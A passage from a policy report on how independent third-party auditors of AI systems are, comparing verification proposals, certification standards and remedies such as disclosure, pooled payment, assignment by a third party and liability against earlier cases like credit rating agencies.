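Fathom also expects competition to improve the tests, predicting a "race to the top" in *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, its summary of a February 2026 workshop. Whether that happens depends on what the buyer wants. A start-up trying to win over a skeptical bank may want a demanding test, because an easy one wouldn't persuade the bank. A developer that buys an assessment only because the law requires it may want a quick and painless one. Competition between Moody's and S&P before 2008 gave issuers much the same thing.

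Fathom partly accepts this distinction. It supports mandatory verification for catastrophic risks and voluntary verification for ordinary injuries and property damage, and says competition is a more natural fit for the voluntary kind. That position is an argument against letting the largest developers choose among competing IVOs, as the FRONTIER Act does. Fathom still praised the bill for licensing competing organizations.

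In that statement, Fathom stressed that the government could revoke an IVO's license if its work was inadequate. This is Fathom's strongest reply, since Moody's faced no comparable threat. The threat would be weaker if there were few IVOs, because revoking one of two licenses would leave every developer with the same assessor. There could easily be few at first, since participants at Fathom's workshop thought that demand for outside assessment was still too weak and that venture investors were hesitant. The FRONTIER Act would at least require a yearly government report on how many IVOs exist, how much work they can handle and how independent they are.

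Fathom's supporters often compare verification to a crash test, as the nonprofit does in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. The crash-test precedent supports having insurers hire the testers, as it does when AIUC makes the same comparison. Fathom doesn't accept corporate donations, including from AI developers, so it has less to gain from lenient tests than a firm that sells certificates.

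### Grading an auditor's independence

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "third-party" for people outside the team that designs, builds and deploys a system. By that definition, another department of the same company might count as a third party.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no question with a scale from 0 to 3 for who controls the auditor. The table's examples come from the cases in earlier sections.

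| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited organization reviews itself | A company that fills in Marsh's self-assessment |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | A software firm's internal reviewers |
| 2 | A separate organization that the audited one pays | AIUC, bond raters, Gujarat's old system |
| 3 | Someone else appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | Gujarat's experimental system |

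Most outside audits of algorithms score a 2, and so would an audit by an IVO that the developer chose and paid. The score could rise to a 3 if an insurer hired AIUC for a fixed fee and the policy guaranteed access to the agent.

A score of 3 doesn't guarantee good advice, because the outside payer may have its own interest in the answer, as the insurers that paid Marsh did. An insurer that hires an AI tester may prefer a high estimate of the risk because it justifies a high premium. The scale helps buyers compare auditors, but they also need to consider the payer's interests.

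Ghanem and Al-Bander add two more scales. One measures whether anyone could have altered the evidence, and the other measures whether the auditor's tools share components with the system being audited. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its grades on the three scales. An assessment that rests entirely on a client's own answers, as Aon's appears to, would probably get a 0 for evidence no matter how independent the assessor was.

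The scale for shared components matters because assessors increasingly use AI to test AI. If the tester's software runs on the same model as the agent it tests, both may miss the same errors. If the mistakes of *n* AI testers have a correlation of *ρ*, the testers are equivalent to only *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten testers are equivalent to about 1.8 independent testers, and adding more would never bring the total above two. An IVO with no financial conflict could still miss a beam that was too light because its software made the same mistake as the contractor's agent.

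### Rules already written for certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that certify companies under ISO 42001, the standard for managing AI. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, which bars a certifier from also offering management-system consultancy. If a firm related to the certifier advised a client, the recognized safeguard is for the certifier to wait at least two years before certifying that client. A certifier must also act when a consultancy claims that hiring them both will make certification easier, faster or cheaper.

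The rules in ISO/IEC 42006 are for certificates on how a company manages AI, so they don't apply to AIUC-1, which certifies individual agents. If they did, AIUC would have trouble working closely with a tiny start-up to put safeguards in place and then certifying them. But even under these rules, the client chooses and pays its certifier.

The EU's AI Act has similar limits. Some high-risk systems need approval from a notified body, an organization that a member state has designated to check products. Article 31 requires the body to be independent of the company whose system it assesses. The body may not help design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, or do consulting that would compromise its judgment. National authorities can suspend or withdraw its status. But the company can usually choose among notified bodies, and for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, companies assess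 their own systems.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose stricter safeguards for auditors of the most advanced models:

- Auditors and developers would have to disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard terms of engagement would stop developers from shopping for a favorable auditor.
- People moving between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction, would have to wait through a cooling-off period.
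- A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would inspect audit firms and could revoke their accreditation, as a similar US body does for firms that audit public companies.

Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They want auditors to label how much each conclusion relies on what the company told them. At the lowest of four levels, much of the conclusion relies on the company's word. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, which Brundage and colleagues think isn't yet feasible.

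Some contributors to this paper would benefit from more auditing. Brundage founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing, and AVERI's funders include Fathom and AIUC, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Staff from Fathom and AIUC also contributed to the paper. But several of the paper's proposals would disadvantage AIUC, which accredits its own auditors and depends on developers' fees.

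### What AI companies propose for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators already examine models under private contracts with developers. Brundage and colleagues found that outsiders can rarely read the terms, and that developers strongly influence the timing and scope of evaluations and what evaluators publish. Even an honest evaluator may therefore be unable to publish its most important finding.

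In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a legal requirement that developers regularly hire at least one evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review of the report, including whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the main conclusions. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish its concerns. The California committee's analysis quotes the proposal at length.

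The right to publish gives outsiders information that the developer didn't write. The independence rule has a gap, because an evaluator with no shares in a developer can still rely on it for most of its income. According to Fathom, Anthropic's framework also suggests pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. OpenAI's proposal leaves developers to hire their own evaluators and gives the government only an advisory role in deciding whether a model goes on sale.

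### Which remedy would have changed which case

The proposals and standards combine five remedies. The table applies them to the cases in earlier sections.

| Remedy | Would probably have helped | Would not have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Toro, which didn't know how much Marsh earned on its policies | Gujarat, where everyone knew that the plants paid |
| Separation of services | Clients whose breach investigators earned money from monitoring software | S&P, whose rating fees alone were enough to raise its ratings |
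| Assignment by a third party | Gujarat, and investors misled by rating shopping | Marsh's clients, who needed to be free to leave |
| Pooled payment | Small AI evaluators that depend on one or two developers | Investors, if issuers had still chosen the rater |
| Liability | Insurers that rely on a managing general agent's tests | Victims whose losses exceed what the assessor can pay |

Disclosure works best when the people relying on an assessment don't already know about a payment and can act on the information. If a SOC 2 report named the software firm that sends the auditor work, and the share of the auditor's work that comes from it, a large buyer would know when to look more closely. The contractor could do less with the same information, because checking the agent costs money and the contractor may have no other vendor.

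Separating services would most affect AIUC and Thoropass, which audits clients that use its own software. The drawback is that the tester who found a fault often knows best how to fix it, and AIUC's customers might have to pay two firms to learn the same system. A compromise would let the tester explain each failure in detail but leave the repair and the insurance to someone else.

Assigning IVOs to developers and paying them from a pool work much better together. Suppose an IVO earns $5 million a year from each of two developers. If it fails one and that developer leaves, it loses half its income. Paying the same money through a pool wouldn't help if the developer could still tell the pool to hire someone else. If the pool also assigned the work, the IVO wouldn't lose income by failing a developer. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that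 many assessors are so small that this kind of dependence threatens their objectivity.

Modest changes to the FRONTIER Act could add both remedies. The Act already lets the Under Secretary collect fees from large developers to fund a public register of them. A larger fee could also pay for assessments, and the Under Secretary could assign each developer an IVO from the licensed list for several years at a time. Developers would still bear the cost but would no longer control who received the money. The government could favor lenient assessments if it wanted the country's AI companies to succeed, so the IVOs would also need the right to publish.

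Legislators have to set liability at an amount that an assessor can pay but would hate to lose. If an assessor charges each client $5 million a year, capping liability at three years' fees would put $15 million at risk per client. That would cover very little of a $1 billion disaster, and compulsory insurance would have to pay the rest. But an IVO with two clients would lose 18 months of its total income over one careless approval, compared with nothing under the current bill.
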